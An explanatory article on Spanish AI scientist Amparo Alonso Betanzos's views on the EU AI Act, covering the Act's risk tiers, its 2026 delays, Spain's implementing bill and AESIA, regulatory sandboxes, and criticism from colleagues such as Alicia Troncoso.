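# Amparo Alonso Betanzos on the EU AI Act and AI regulation

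## Who is Amparo Alonso Betanzos, and which rules is she talking about?

Amparo Alonso Betanzos (Vigo, 1961) is a Spanish engineer and professor of computer science and artificial intelligence at the University of A Coruña, in Galicia. She also comments on AI and its regulation for general readers, mostly in the Galician and Spanish press. Most of her discussion of regulation concerns the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of the most important ones.

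### Her work and her public roles

She trained as a chemical engineer. One of her first research projects used computers to monitor pregnancies. According to a teaching guide from the Xunta de Galicia, the regional government, she always speaks of it with pride because her career began with research centred on women. She did research at the Medical College of Georgia in the United States and in the applied physics department at Santiago de Compostela, and has worked on AI for wind turbines and car manufacturing. At the University of A Coruña, she has coordinated LIDIA, the AI research and development laboratory, and does her research at CITIC, the centre for information and communications technology.

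In July 2026 she won the José García Santesmases national computing prize, which the Spanish computing society SCIE and the BBVA Foundation award jointly. *La catedrática de la UDC Amparo Alonso, Premio Nacional de Informática* (Rivas Núñez, 2026) lists among her main contributions machine-learning methods that consider transparency and efficiency as well as the traditional evaluation metrics. At the ceremony that autumn she told the audience, "We need a powerful and innovative AI, but not at any price." *Amparo Alonso recibe o Premio Nacional de Informática José García Santesmases* (Código Cero, 2026) also reports that she asked for AI that people can understand, adapt and control. She was talking about the direction of the technology, not about a law, though the AI Act does require some of the same things, including human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk.

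She was president of AEPIA, the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence, from 2013 to 2021, according to the official CV that La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish prime minister's office, published in April 2026. The Xunta's guide still lists her as president, but it is out of date. AEPIA (2024) gave her its 2024 distinction. According to the same CV, she sat on the government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence until 2025, with no starting date given, and now sits on the Spanish Research Ethics Committee, which is attached to the science ministry. She also contributed as an expert to HispanIA 2040, a report from the government's foresight office on what AI will mean for Spain in the coming decades. The prime minister attended its presentation in Madrid on 20 January 2025, according to CITIC's *HispanIA 2040 sets priorities for ethical and sustainable AI* (2025).

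Her newest post is on an advisory committee at AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence. The committee advises the "Ideas Lab" that AESIA launched on 9 April 2026 in A Coruña, where the agency has its seat. The digital ministry, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026), described the committee as some thirty people from universities, public bodies, companies and unions. AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026) lists Alonso Betanzos among the academic members. She has therefore advised the ministry behind the Spanish law and now advises the agency that will apply much of it. Readers of her columns should know this, but it is no reason to discount her arguments, and none of these posts shows that she contributed to the text of the AI Act or of the Spanish bill.

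### Where her views are on record

Most of what she has published for a general audience is short. *Artículos de Amparo Alonso*, the index of her signed pieces in the Galician daily La Voz de Galicia, runs from 2019 to May 2026. It lists a handful of articles up to December 2023, none until May 2025, and then eleven in a year. During the gap, the EU signed the AI Act, the Act entered into force and the first bans began to apply, so no column in the index responds to these events as they happened. None of the titles mentions the Act. The closest are one from November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit on AI safety in Britain, about technology moving faster than legislation, and one from December 2023 about AI, ethics and rights.

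Only the columns are entirely her own text. Interviews print her answers, but a journalist chose the questions and usually cut the replies. Reports of talks vary in how closely they follow her words. Código Cero quoted whole sentences from her prize speech, so it is good evidence for those sentences. CITIC's *Amparo Alonso analyses the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) covers a seminar in Santiago where she spoke alongside several other experts, and it gives her themes (governance, knowledge, education and values) in the centre's own wording. A magazine piece from the insurer MAPFRE mostly paraphrases her. Such summaries are fairly reliable about her topic but much less so about her emphasis, and when a writer condenses a whole panel, it can be hard to tell which speaker a phrase belongs to.

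### What the AI Act requires

The Act takes a risk-based approach, in which more dangerous uses of a system carry heavier duties. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out four levels of risk, and a single employer could encounter all of them.

An employer may not use software to analyse the faces and voices of staff and find out who is "unmotivated", because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. The employer may use an algorithm to screen job applicants, but this is a high-risk system, so its provider must have a risk management system, keep logs, control data quality, make human oversight possible and register the product in an EU database. A chatbot that answers applicants' questions belongs to the third level, where the main duty is transparency, so applicants must be told that they are talking to a machine. The company's spam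 filter belongs to the last level, which carries no duties under the Act. An estimate from the time of the original proposal put 85% of AI systems at this level.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure, border control and justice. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, and an AI system that serves as a safety component in such a product can also count as high-risk. AI for antenatal monitoring, the field where Alonso Betanzos started, could well fall under Annex I today.

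The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It treats a model as one component of an AI system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. Large generative models can serve so many purposes that classifying them by use does not work well, so the Act places duties directly on the companies that make them. Article 53 requires these companies to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. For the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires companies to test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

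The European Commission and the member states share enforcement. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Through its AI Office, it also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this to systems built on a model from the same corporate group and spelled out the Office's powers to inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities supervise most of the rest, along with some systems that would otherwise fall to the Office, for example in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The Commission, not AESIA, therefore supervises the best-known chatbots, because their makers also develop the underlying models.

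Banned practices carry the highest fine, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is more. Breaches of the high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and Article 101 sets the same maximum for makers of general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million for a banned practice. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €350,000 for the same breach.

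### The timetable in December 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, popularly called the "Digital Omnibus on AI", delayed the duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for AI in regulated products. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have started. The calendar below follows the regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

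| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name authorities and set penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; older generators must mark their output as artificial |
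| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products of Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The legislators' reason was that the technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were all late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider who follows the official standards will be presumed to conform to the law. Without those standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the law's general terms require. The same regulation also softened the AI literacy duty, so companies no longer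 have to "ensure" that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their learning.

The claim in the Omnibus's preamble that none of this lowers the level of protection is debatable, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The main exception is for public authorities, which have a later deadline. Each month of delay therefore adds more systems that the high-risk rules may never cover. The applicant-screening tool from the example above can go on sale in December 2026 without meeting any of the high-risk requirements, and it can remain exempt as long as its design doesn't change significantly. All the columns in La Voz's index date from before this change became law.

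### How Spain applies the Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly and Spain does not have to copy it into Spanish law. But Spain does have to name supervisors and set penalties, and under Spanish law only a statute can define offences and set fines for them. The government approved a first draft of that statute on 11 March 2025 and announced an urgent procedure. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital expected authorities to be able to use the draft's penalties to punish banned practices from 2 August 2025 (*El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley*, 2025).

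The cabinet did not approve the bill and send it to Congress, the lower house of parliament, until 26 May 2026, as the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) announced that day. The text is in the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). On 8 June the chamber's governing board referred it to the Committee on Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation, with amendments due by 30 June. That referral, also described in an August 2026 dossier from the documentation department of the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), is the last stage that can be confirmed. By the time parliament received the bill, Spain had missed the European deadline for national penalties by more than nine months. Until parliament passes it, AESIA does not have the fining powers that the bill would give it.

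The bill divides supervision among several authorities so that each oversees a field it knows. The data protection agency (AEPD) gets border management and biometric identification, and the General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) gets AI in the courts. Regulated products stay with the bodies that already supervise each sector. The government's slides on the bill, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, add the financial supervisors: the Bank of Spain, the securities regulator CNMV and the directorate for insurance and pension funds. AESIA supervises whatever the others do not, and it would run a single window for complaints so that citizens don't have to work out which authority is responsible. The bill does not cover general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises.

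The government's 2025 draft would have had the Central Electoral Board supervise AI that affects democratic processes, but the bill gives AESIA supervision of high-risk systems of this kind. The bill's preamble notes that the AI Act requires supervisors in the field of justice and democracy to have a special status of independence. Yet AESIA's list of April 2026 shows that the agency's president, María González Veracruz, was also secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a senior post in the ministry that proposed the bill. The bill would give AESIA a new legal form within six months, with the stated aim of letting it carry out its functions properly. Public bodies that break the rules would receive a warning and an order to correct the fault, while companies would face fines.

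## Why does she want public rules for AI, and what should they protect?

Alonso Betanzos argues that AI is changing society too much for technology companies alone to decide its direction. She wants rules that protect privacy, prevent discrimination and give people democratic access to the technology. She made the political part of this argument in press interviews in autumn 2026, but her fullest account of the harms is in an academic paper she wrote two years earlier.

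### Who decides what kind of AI there is

Before opening the Xornadas da Filosofía, a philosophy conference in Vigo, on 19 October 2026, she told the local daily Atlántico that AI affects customs, companies and everyday life as well as technology (Baena, *Amparo Alonso*, 2026). She therefore wanted "more ethics" to regulate companies in their research and to ensure unbiased development and democratic access.

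She then described three types of AI development. The Chinese type is under government control, the American belongs to "the big companies of Trump's circle", and the European consists of small companies and is concerned with ethical regulation. Baena also writes that she recognises the danger of Americans who favour self-regulation, where companies set and police their own rules. The word "danger" is Baena's, and the quotation that follows contains only Alonso Betanzos's remark that they even want to rename AI "superintelligence".

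She had already made this comparison in *La inteligencia artificial y la prospectiva*, an article she wrote at the end of 2021, where she described a "war" dynamic between the United States and China. American companies were ahead, and China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030 through huge research spending and the fusion of military and civil policy. The EU had chosen a "third way" of keeping its research talent and promoting AI that is robust, transparent, auditable and centred on people. In Vigo she put more weight on who controls the technology than she had in 2021, when she was mainly comparing competitors.

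The Vigo version oversimplifies the world's AI rules, as her own earlier work shows. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which she submitted to the journal of Spain's Royal Academy of Sciences in September 2024, notes that the White House had issued an executive order on safe AI, that Colorado had passed a law and that California had just passed several bills. It adds that China had legislated on recommendation systems and generative AI. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so the Vigo version fits the US in 2026 better than in 2024, but it still leaves out state laws.

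The contrast between large and small companies has better support. According to figures in the same paper, private investors put €62.5 billion into American AI in 2023, compared with €9 billion in the EU and Britain combined and €7.3 billion in China. But if the most widely used systems come from large American companies, the good intentions of small European ones won't protect many Europeans, so the rules have to bind foreign companies too.

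On 16 September 2026, Quincemil, the A Coruña section of the newspaper El Español, published an interview with Alonso Betanzos, *¿Es realmente peligrosa la inteligencia artificial?* (2026). In its summary, she insists that we must decide "what type of AI we want as soon as possible" and that "we cannot let the tech companies handle this".

Neither statement is strictly a call for binding law. A society can also steer AI through public funding, through what its hospitals and schools buy, or through professional codes, and "more ethics" could mean any of these. She is clearer in the 2025 paper, where she writes that companies must develop AI that complies with emerging regulations, and that ensuring compliance is essential for privacy, transparency and legal liability as well as for ethical reasons. So she does want law, although she often asks for it in ethical terms.

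### The alarm of September 2026

The Quincemil interview appeared while Spanish media were discussing whether humans could lose control of AI. Its headline includes the quotation "It is not the first time that alarms have gone off", presumably also hers. Three days later, Europa Press' *Expertos ante una posible pérdida de control de la IA* (2026) reported that experts warned against both alarmism and indifference. The next day, the director of AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency that Alonso Betanzos advises, denied that AI was running wild and asked for more transparency and responsibility, according to Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026).

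In Vigo a month later, she took a similar line, telling Baena that people should distinguish the technology from Hollywood science fiction because the films can make AI seem somewhat out of control, "and it is not so". This is compatible with the urgency of her September remarks. When she said that companies should not handle the technology alone, she was describing the problem that it can work as its makers intend and still be in the wrong hands.

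Concerns about controlling AI also appear outside Hollywood. The AI Act's own preamble, in its discussion of the most capable general-purpose models, mentions unintended problems of control over systems that do not follow human intent. Her reply in Vigo addresses the public image of AI but not the technical argument. Her 2025 paper comes a little closer. It calls the suggestion that GPT-4 was an early form of general AI "highly debatable" and points to the model's weak reasoning and limited common sense. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and AI systems have become much better at reasoning since, so the passage is poor evidence of what she thinks about the systems of 2026.

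She does take some security dangers seriously. Both the 2021 article and the 2025 paper list autonomous weapons and fake images among the threats. The AI Act, which she supports, covers deepfakes but excludes systems used only for military or defence purposes, including military autonomous weapons.

### Privacy and personal data

Baena introduces her as a firm defender of big data, the large-scale collection and analysis of information. She needs the data that privacy law restricts. She told Baena that European legislation aims to secure citizens' privacy when others handle their data, and that the heads of some American companies had explained their "different position". She did not name the companies or the law. The main European privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is older than the AI Act and separate from it.

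She qualified this by saying that generations understand privacy differently, and that young people attach a different importance to social networks and to exposing their lives. She added that control over personal data also depends on each person's responsibility.

In the second remark, she presents individual care as an addition to the law by saying "also". The remark could still be used to argue for weaker rules, because a company can reply that users chose to share their data. But individual care cannot do very much, since people can decide what to post but cannot check how a hospital stores medical records or what a model infers about them from other people's data.

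The paper puts the responsibility mostly on those who hold the data. It distinguishes data privacy, which means protecting people's identities and using their data only with consent and for stated purposes, from access security, which means keeping intruders out. In her example, an unauthorised person obtains and reveals the medical record of someone who has recovered from cancer. An insurer may then refuse to cover the patient, however careful the patient has been. Her standard of consent is stricter than the GDPR, under which consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, and AI developers have used that ground to justify training on personal data.

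### Bias, explanations and blame

In the Vigo interview, Alonso Betanzos mentioned "unbiased development" without explaining it, but she had already explained it through cases in the paper. One is an American hospital algorithm, exposed in 2019, meant to predict which patients would need extra medical attention. It relied on how much each patient's care had cost. Because of economic disparities, less money had often been spent on Black patients than on white patients in similar health, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. After researchers found the problem, a correction reduced the bias by 80%.

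The case is a good argument for outside scrutiny. The discrimination could happen without anyone intending it, and no single patient could have noticed it, because it appears only when someone compares results for whole groups. The paper also cites facial recognition, which is less accurate for women and people with darker skin and has contributed to wrongful arrests, and early voice assistants, whose female voices and submissive manner reinforced a stereotype. She proposes fairness audits, more diverse data and decisions that people can understand.

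The AI Act includes part of this. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible biases and take steps against them. But for most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, providers may assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. She does not specify who should do the audits she wants. If the company does them itself, that would be close to the self-regulation she distrusts, although the company would be checking itself against public requirements and could be fined.

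She also distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency means being able to understand how a system works, including its data and algorithms. Explainability means that a person can learn, in clear terms, why the system reached a particular result. She writes that people should know on what basis an algorithm denies them a loan or diagnoses a disease. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them relies on a high-risk system from Annex III, which includes credit scoring. AI in medical devices generally comes under Annex I, which the right does not cover.

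The paper divides responsibility among designers, who must build safe and unbiased systems; the organisations that deploy them, which must follow the rules; and users, who must understand a system's limits. She asks whether the programmer, the distributor, the maintenance technician or the driver should answer for an accident with a self-driving car, but leaves the question open. The AI Act doesn't settle it either, because it sets duties and fines but leaves compensation for victims mostly to other laws, such as those on defective products.

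### The Ethics Guidelines and the law

Much of this vocabulary comes from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. These non-binding guidelines set out seven requirements, which the table compares with her statements and with what the AI Act makes compulsory. Her statements are dated by when she made them, so the paper published in 2025 is listed as 2024.

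| Requirement of the guidelines | Her statements | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People at the centre (2021); AI that people can control (prize speech, 2026) | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robust AI (2021); secure access to data (2024) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems |
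| Privacy and data governance | Consent and stated purposes (2024); respect for privacy (October 2026) | Data quality for high-risk systems; the GDPR governs personal data |
| Transparency | Understandable systems and decisions (2024) | Documentation and instructions for high-risk systems; chatbots must identify themselves as machines |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Audits and diverse data (2024); unbiased development (October 2026) | Checks for bias in the data of high-risk systems |
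| Societal and environmental well-being | Lower energy use, less inequality between countries (2024) | Mostly voluntary codes; makers of general-purpose models must document energy use |
| Accountability | Someone must answer for harm (2024) | Duties and fines for companies |

The guidelines are the first reference in the 2021 article, which also cites the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. The 2025 paper calls adherence to the guidelines' principles "crucial" and then discusses six "fundamental aspects". These are her own selection, though they could easily be mistaken for the official list. She gives separate headings to environmental sustainability and social justice but not to human oversight or technical robustness. She says only that the Act is "broadly based on a risk-level approach" and doesn't go through the levels.

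In her one comment on oversight in the paper, she writes that some of the regulations she mentions require human experts to make the final decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine. The AI Act requires designers to make human oversight possible and organisations to assign competent people to it, but it does not require a human to make every decision.

Her environmental demands go furthest beyond the Act, which sets no limit on the energy a model may use. She says training GPT-3 took about 1,300 megawatt-hours of electricity. She asks for "green" AI, meaning both systems that use less energy and systems that help with problems such as waste or climate change. Ideally, she writes, AI would reach net zero emissions.

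Two of her requests in Vigo also go beyond the Act. She asked for ethics to regulate companies "in research", but the Act exempts systems that a company or university develops solely for scientific research, and it generally does not cover other products until someone tests them in real conditions or puts them on the market. She also asked for democratic access. Suarez Puga (2026) describes two aims of the Act in *¿Regular Para Innovar?*: common rules for the single market, and the protection of fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. Neither aim gives anyone a right to use AI. Alonso Betanzos did not define democratic access in Vigo. The closest idea in the paper is a concern that a few rich countries will capture most of the benefits, and a hope that virtual doctors and teachers could bring cheap, good services to places that have none.

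She values the technology she wants regulated. In Vigo she called AI's benefits "enormous" and gave the example of medicine, where she says it has made diagnosis predictive, preventive, participatory and personalised.

Her newspaper columns may well say more about what the law should do. Her December 2023 column appeared in La Voz de Galicia within days of the political deal on the AI Act, and later titles mention democracy, autonomous AI and feminism. But the titles show only what the columns are about, so the columns can't count as evidence for any of the positions above.

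### Alicia Troncoso's objections

Alicia Troncoso, a colleague of Alonso Betanzos who also wants regulation, has made some of the most useful criticism of the European approach. She is a professor of computer science at Pablo de Olavide University in Seville and president of AEPIA, the association of AI researchers that Alonso Betanzos used to lead. Speaking to the news agency Efe for Vilasoa Boo's *Expertos piden regular la IA por su impacto negativo en las mujeres* (1 November 2026), she called the AI Act "the beginning of a long road" and made three objections to relying on it. She was not responding to Alonso Betanzos, and there is no known reply.

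Troncoso's first objection is that the lines between the Act's risk levels are very thin. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work, but a shop may use the same software on its customers as a high-risk system if it meets the requirements. In a call centre, software that detects anger in customers' voices also picks up the employees' voices. Troncoso therefore wants more regulation and clear responsibility for the errors of systems in real use. Alonso Betanzos's question about the self-driving car is close to the demand for clear responsibility, but she has said nothing about the risk levels that answers Troncoso's objection to them.

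Troncoso also predicts that the Act will soon be incomplete, though not obsolete. In the same article, Idoia Salazar, who heads OdiseIA, an observatory of AI's social and ethical impact, fears that it could soon be obsolete and wants it constantly revised. Alonso Betanzos pointed to the underlying problem in 2024, when she noted that the final Act covers generative models that were not being considered when the Commission proposed it in 2021. The law has some ways to keep up. For example, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law. New bans are harder because they need the full legislative process, as the one on sexual deepfakes did in 2026. Troncoso's prediction is therefore plausible, but it is a reason to keep amending the Act rather than do without it.

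In her most far-reaching objection, she said, according to Vilasoa Boo, that international regulation is the only way forward, because companies develop and host many of the large models in other countries and do not have to meet European standards. The claim about standards is too strong as a statement of law. The Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so an American firm that offers its chatbot in Spain has to comply.

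Her point is stronger in practice. The Act gives the EU no control over a model that nobody offers or uses there, even if someone abroad uses it to produce propaganda that Europeans later read. Fining a company with no staff or assets in Europe is also difficult. And rules about how a model must behave don't remove the dependence that Troncoso describes, in which foreign owners could withdraw their models or raise prices abusively and bring many Spanish computer systems to a halt.

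Alonso Betanzos and Troncoso largely agree on international rules. Two years before Troncoso's interview, Alonso Betanzos wrote, "Ultimately, for AI to benefit society, its governance must be rooted in international cooperation." She warned that separate regional rules could split the world's AI into blocs, and she shared Troncoso's concern for poorer countries, where models trained on data from rich ones can perform badly. But she saw cooperation as the long-term solution and wanted action in the meantime on specific problems such as privacy, bias and transparency.

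She was also fairly optimistic about the long term. She wrote that nations were "starting to align on key principles" and cited the AI Safety Summit, a G7 code of conduct, China's regulation, the AI Act and the American executive order. Trump revoked the American order ten weeks after the journal accepted her paper on 11 November 2024.

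## Does she think European rules hold back Spanish researchers and companies?

Alonso Betanzos is not known to have blamed European AI rules for holding back Spanish researchers or companies. In her fullest statement on the subject, from late 2021, she wrote that suitable regulation and coordinated investment would strengthen European AI. She blamed Spain's problems on a shortage of experts, too little long-term investment and red tape. But the AI Act was only a proposal then, so she could only predict its effects.

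### What she thinks holds Spain back

Alonso's 2021 article describes Spain as better at AI research than at using the results. A 2018 study by the consultancy Roland Berger had ranked Spain fourth in Europe for both research groups and start-ups. Yet fewer than 30% of Spanish companies used AI.

She named the lack of experts as one of the biggest obstacles for companies. Fewer than 2% of their employees had academic training in information technology (IT), and 97% of small and medium-sized firms gave their staff no IT training. She suggested that universities run short courses for company staff, and that specialists move more freely between companies and research centres. Many researchers had already left for countries with better pay and promotion.

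She also wanted more investment, sustained over the long term despite recessions and changes of government. Venture capital was less active in Europe than in the United States, and the Spanish and Galician AI strategies had arrived later than those of France and Germany, with smaller budgets.

Only one of her complaints in the article resembles the critics' case. She lists "trabas burocráticas", or bureaucratic obstacles, among the problems that could push companies to look for more flexible places to work. She doesn't say which obstacles she means, and they can't have included the duties of the AI Act. In the next sentence, she says the solution has to come within a regulatory framework that creates a single digital market. This is a common business argument for EU law, since a company that meets one set of rules can sell in 27 countries. Elsewhere, citing the proposed AI Act, she writes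 that an "adequate" regulatory strategy, with coordinated investment, could put Europe in a good position to lead.

She expected the share of Spanish companies using AI to reach as much as 80% by around 2025, but the official figure for that year was about a fifth of companies with ten or more employees. Her 30% and the official figure may not measure the same thing, but her forecast was still far too high. The Act's high-risk duties are unlikely to be the main reason for the shortfall, because they had not yet taken effect.

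### "We have to be more agile"

On 3 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley summit ended, La Voz de Galicia published a piece under her name with the headline "Technology moves faster than legislation, we have to be more agile". The headline could mean that lawmakers should act faster, or that they should write lighter laws. Her 2021 article supports the first reading, because there she asked for quicker public action, noting that Spain's strategies were late and underfunded, "so we need to be more agile". But newspapers often write their contributors' headlines, so the headline's wording may not be hers.

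The title of her July 2025 column is a question about the direction of research in Galicia, and it does not show whether she thinks regulation affects that direction.

On 7 November 2025, she spoke about the Spanish AI strategy at a seminar in Santiago organised by the archdiocese. The other speakers were Senén Barro, who directs a research centre at the University of Santiago; Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras, a member of a European Commission expert group; and Ulises Cortés of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. According to CITIC's summary, all four agreed on the need for people-centred AI that can balance innovation with ethical and social responsibility. That position is so general that a strong critic of the AI Act could agree with it.

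The Corunna Innovate Summit of 15 and 16 October 2026 gave her a better chance to be specific. Código Cero's *Amparo Alonso (CITIC da UDC) aborda os retos da intelixencia artificial* (2026) announced a talk on the challenges of AI whose title included innovation, ethics, sustainability and regulation. It was published six days before the summit, so it shows what she planned to discuss but not what she said.

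### The supervisor as an opportunity for Galicia

Alonso Betanzos supported A Coruña's bid to host AESIA. Her column of 26 October 2022 was headlined "Galicia, ready to host the artificial intelligence agency". The cabinet chose the city on 5 December, the same day it gave the Spanish Space Agency to Seville. The Ministerio de Política Territorial (2022) counted 37 bids for the two agencies and said that 92 companies and other bodies had taken part in A Coruña's bid. According to ESMARTCITY (2022), the reasons for the choice included the international projects of Galician university research centres and the prospect of closer cooperation with northern Portugal.

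A year later she was still enthusiastic. In an article about her appointment to Spain's Royal Academy of Sciences (CITIC, 2023), she said the excitement over AESIA "was noticeable in the street". She added that sustainability was one of the agency's priorities, which helped to put her centre's work "on the global technology map". She was describing a supervisor that attracts attention and talent to local research.

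This is a reasonable hope, but it concerns the agency's location more than the effect of its rules. A Coruña can gain jobs and contacts from AESIA even if the law proves expensive for companies in the rest of Spain. Her university also had an interest in the bid. The benefits were also slow to arrive, since AESIA only began on-site work in the city in February 2025, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *La AESIA comienza su actividad presencial en la ciudad de A Coruña* (2025).

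In the same 2023 article, she complained that scientists have more and more bureaucracy on top of research and teaching, leaving them little time to talk to the public. She did not mention AI law.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

The AI Act addresses the worry about innovation mainly through regulatory sandboxes, in which a company or university develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it.

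A developer applies to the national authority, which should decide within three months. If it accepts, they agree on a plan for what the developer will test, for how long and under what conditions. During the tests, the authority gives guidance on what the law requires and watches for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can stop the project if nobody can reduce a serious risk. At the end, it writes an exit report on the activities and results. The developer can show this report to the bodies that later check the product, and they must take it into account in the developer's favour. The report is made public only if both the developer and the authority agree.

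The developer also cannot be fined for breaching the AI Act in the sandbox if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection covers another law, such as the GDPR, only if the authority responsible for that law took part in the supervision and gave guidance.

A sandbox does not waive liability for harm, so an injured patient can still claim compensation. Nor does it certify the product, which must still go through the normal checks before it goes on sale. The Act does relax one data rule by letting sandbox projects in fields of substantial public interest, such as disease detection, reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The developer must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment and delete it afterwards.

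### Spain's pilot

The Spanish government approved the decree for a pilot sandbox in November 2023, before the EU had agreed on the final AI Act, but progress was then slow. In June 2024, AESIA (2024) still listed "create the innovation sandbox" among its plans, and the call for applicants came only at the end of that year. In April 2025 the digital ministry selected twelve high-risk systems, from fields including employment, biometrics, critical infrastructure and medical diagnosis.

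The pilot's main published result is a set of sixteen guides to complying with the Act, which AESIA released in December 2025. The first, *Guía introductoria al Reglamento de IA*, is for readers new to the law, and the others cover specific duties such as risk management and human oversight. The guides are useful to companies that were not in the pilot. But they are manuals, so a small company can't learn from them how much time or money the twelve participants spent on compliance. The pilot also could not test how much the protection from fines is worth, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply and breaching them carried no fines.

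Alonso Betanzos does not mention sandboxes in any of the statements above. In a 2023 article, CITIC praises Spain as a pioneer for approving the decree, but that passage does not quote her.

### Exemptions for research and help for small companies

The Act exempts pure research and work done before a system is sold or tested in the real world. These exemptions depend on what people do with the system, so universities don't qualify automatically. If a computer science department builds a program to study how machines grade essays, the program is exempt. If the university then uses it to grade students, the program becomes high-risk, because education is one of the sensitive areas in Annex III. The Act also mostly exempts researchers who release a system under a free and open-source licence, unless the system is high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties.

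Small companies get help with the duties, but few exemptions from them. They have priority access to sandboxes, normally free of charge. They can use a shorter form for their technical documentation, and the bodies that assess products must take company size into account when setting fees. The smallest firms can run a simpler quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products in line with the law. But a company with five employees that sells software for screening job applicants must still check its data for bias and make human oversight possible, just like a company with 5,000.

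### An example: from the laboratory to the maternity ward

The following hypothetical example does not come from Alonso Betanzos, although she worked on antenatal monitoring early in her career. A university group builds a model that reads a baby's heart rate before birth and warns doctors of distress. The group tests the model on patients and then licenses it to a small company, which sells it to hospitals.

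| Step | Duties under the AI Act | Main duties under other laws |
|---|---|---|
| The group trains the model on old hospital records | None, because of the research exemptions | Data protection; ethics review |
| The group tests it on patients | The exemption for work before sale no longer applies; a sandbox is one option | Medical device rules on clinical studies; informed consent |
| The company sells it | The full high-risk duties, from 2 August 2028 | Medical device certification |
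| A hospital uses it | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it and keep logs, from the same date | Duties to patients; data protection |

The second step is the hardest to classify. The group might argue that it is still doing pure science, so the exemption for scientific research covers the test. That argument is weak if the group is already negotiating a licence, because research is then no longer the system's sole purpose. Medical device law will probably affect the test more than the AI Act does. That law sets special conditions for studies on pregnant women, which apply whatever the group plans to do with the model.

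At the third step, most of the responsibility passes to the company, which the Act calls the "provider" because it puts the product on the market under its own name. The company needs a written agreement with the university covering the information and technical access required to comply. For example, if the group trained the model on records from a single hospital, the company needs to know that to judge whether the model will work elsewhere. A research group that documented its work poorly in the exempt phase could therefore make its own model hard to sell.

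The company can combine much of its AI Act paperwork with the paperwork that medical device law already requires. If its turnover is €2 million, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €60,000, or 3% of turnover. If it starts selling before August 2028, the exemption for older systems applies, though the monitor still needs its medical certificate.

In this example, the Act adds little to the cost of research but much more to the cost of bringing a product to market. In 2021, Alonso Betanzos saw that second stage as Spain's weakness and said it was essential to turn research into business more quickly.

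### Do the rules cost Europe innovation?

Critics of the rules begin with how widely AI can be used. In *IA, Europa, España y el dilema regulación-innovación*, García Mexía calls AI a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. If the comparison is right, a rule that slows adoption harms every industry, not only companies that make AI. But the comparison also supports some regulation, since faults in a technology that everybody uses can do harm almost anywhere, and governments regulate electricity heavily.

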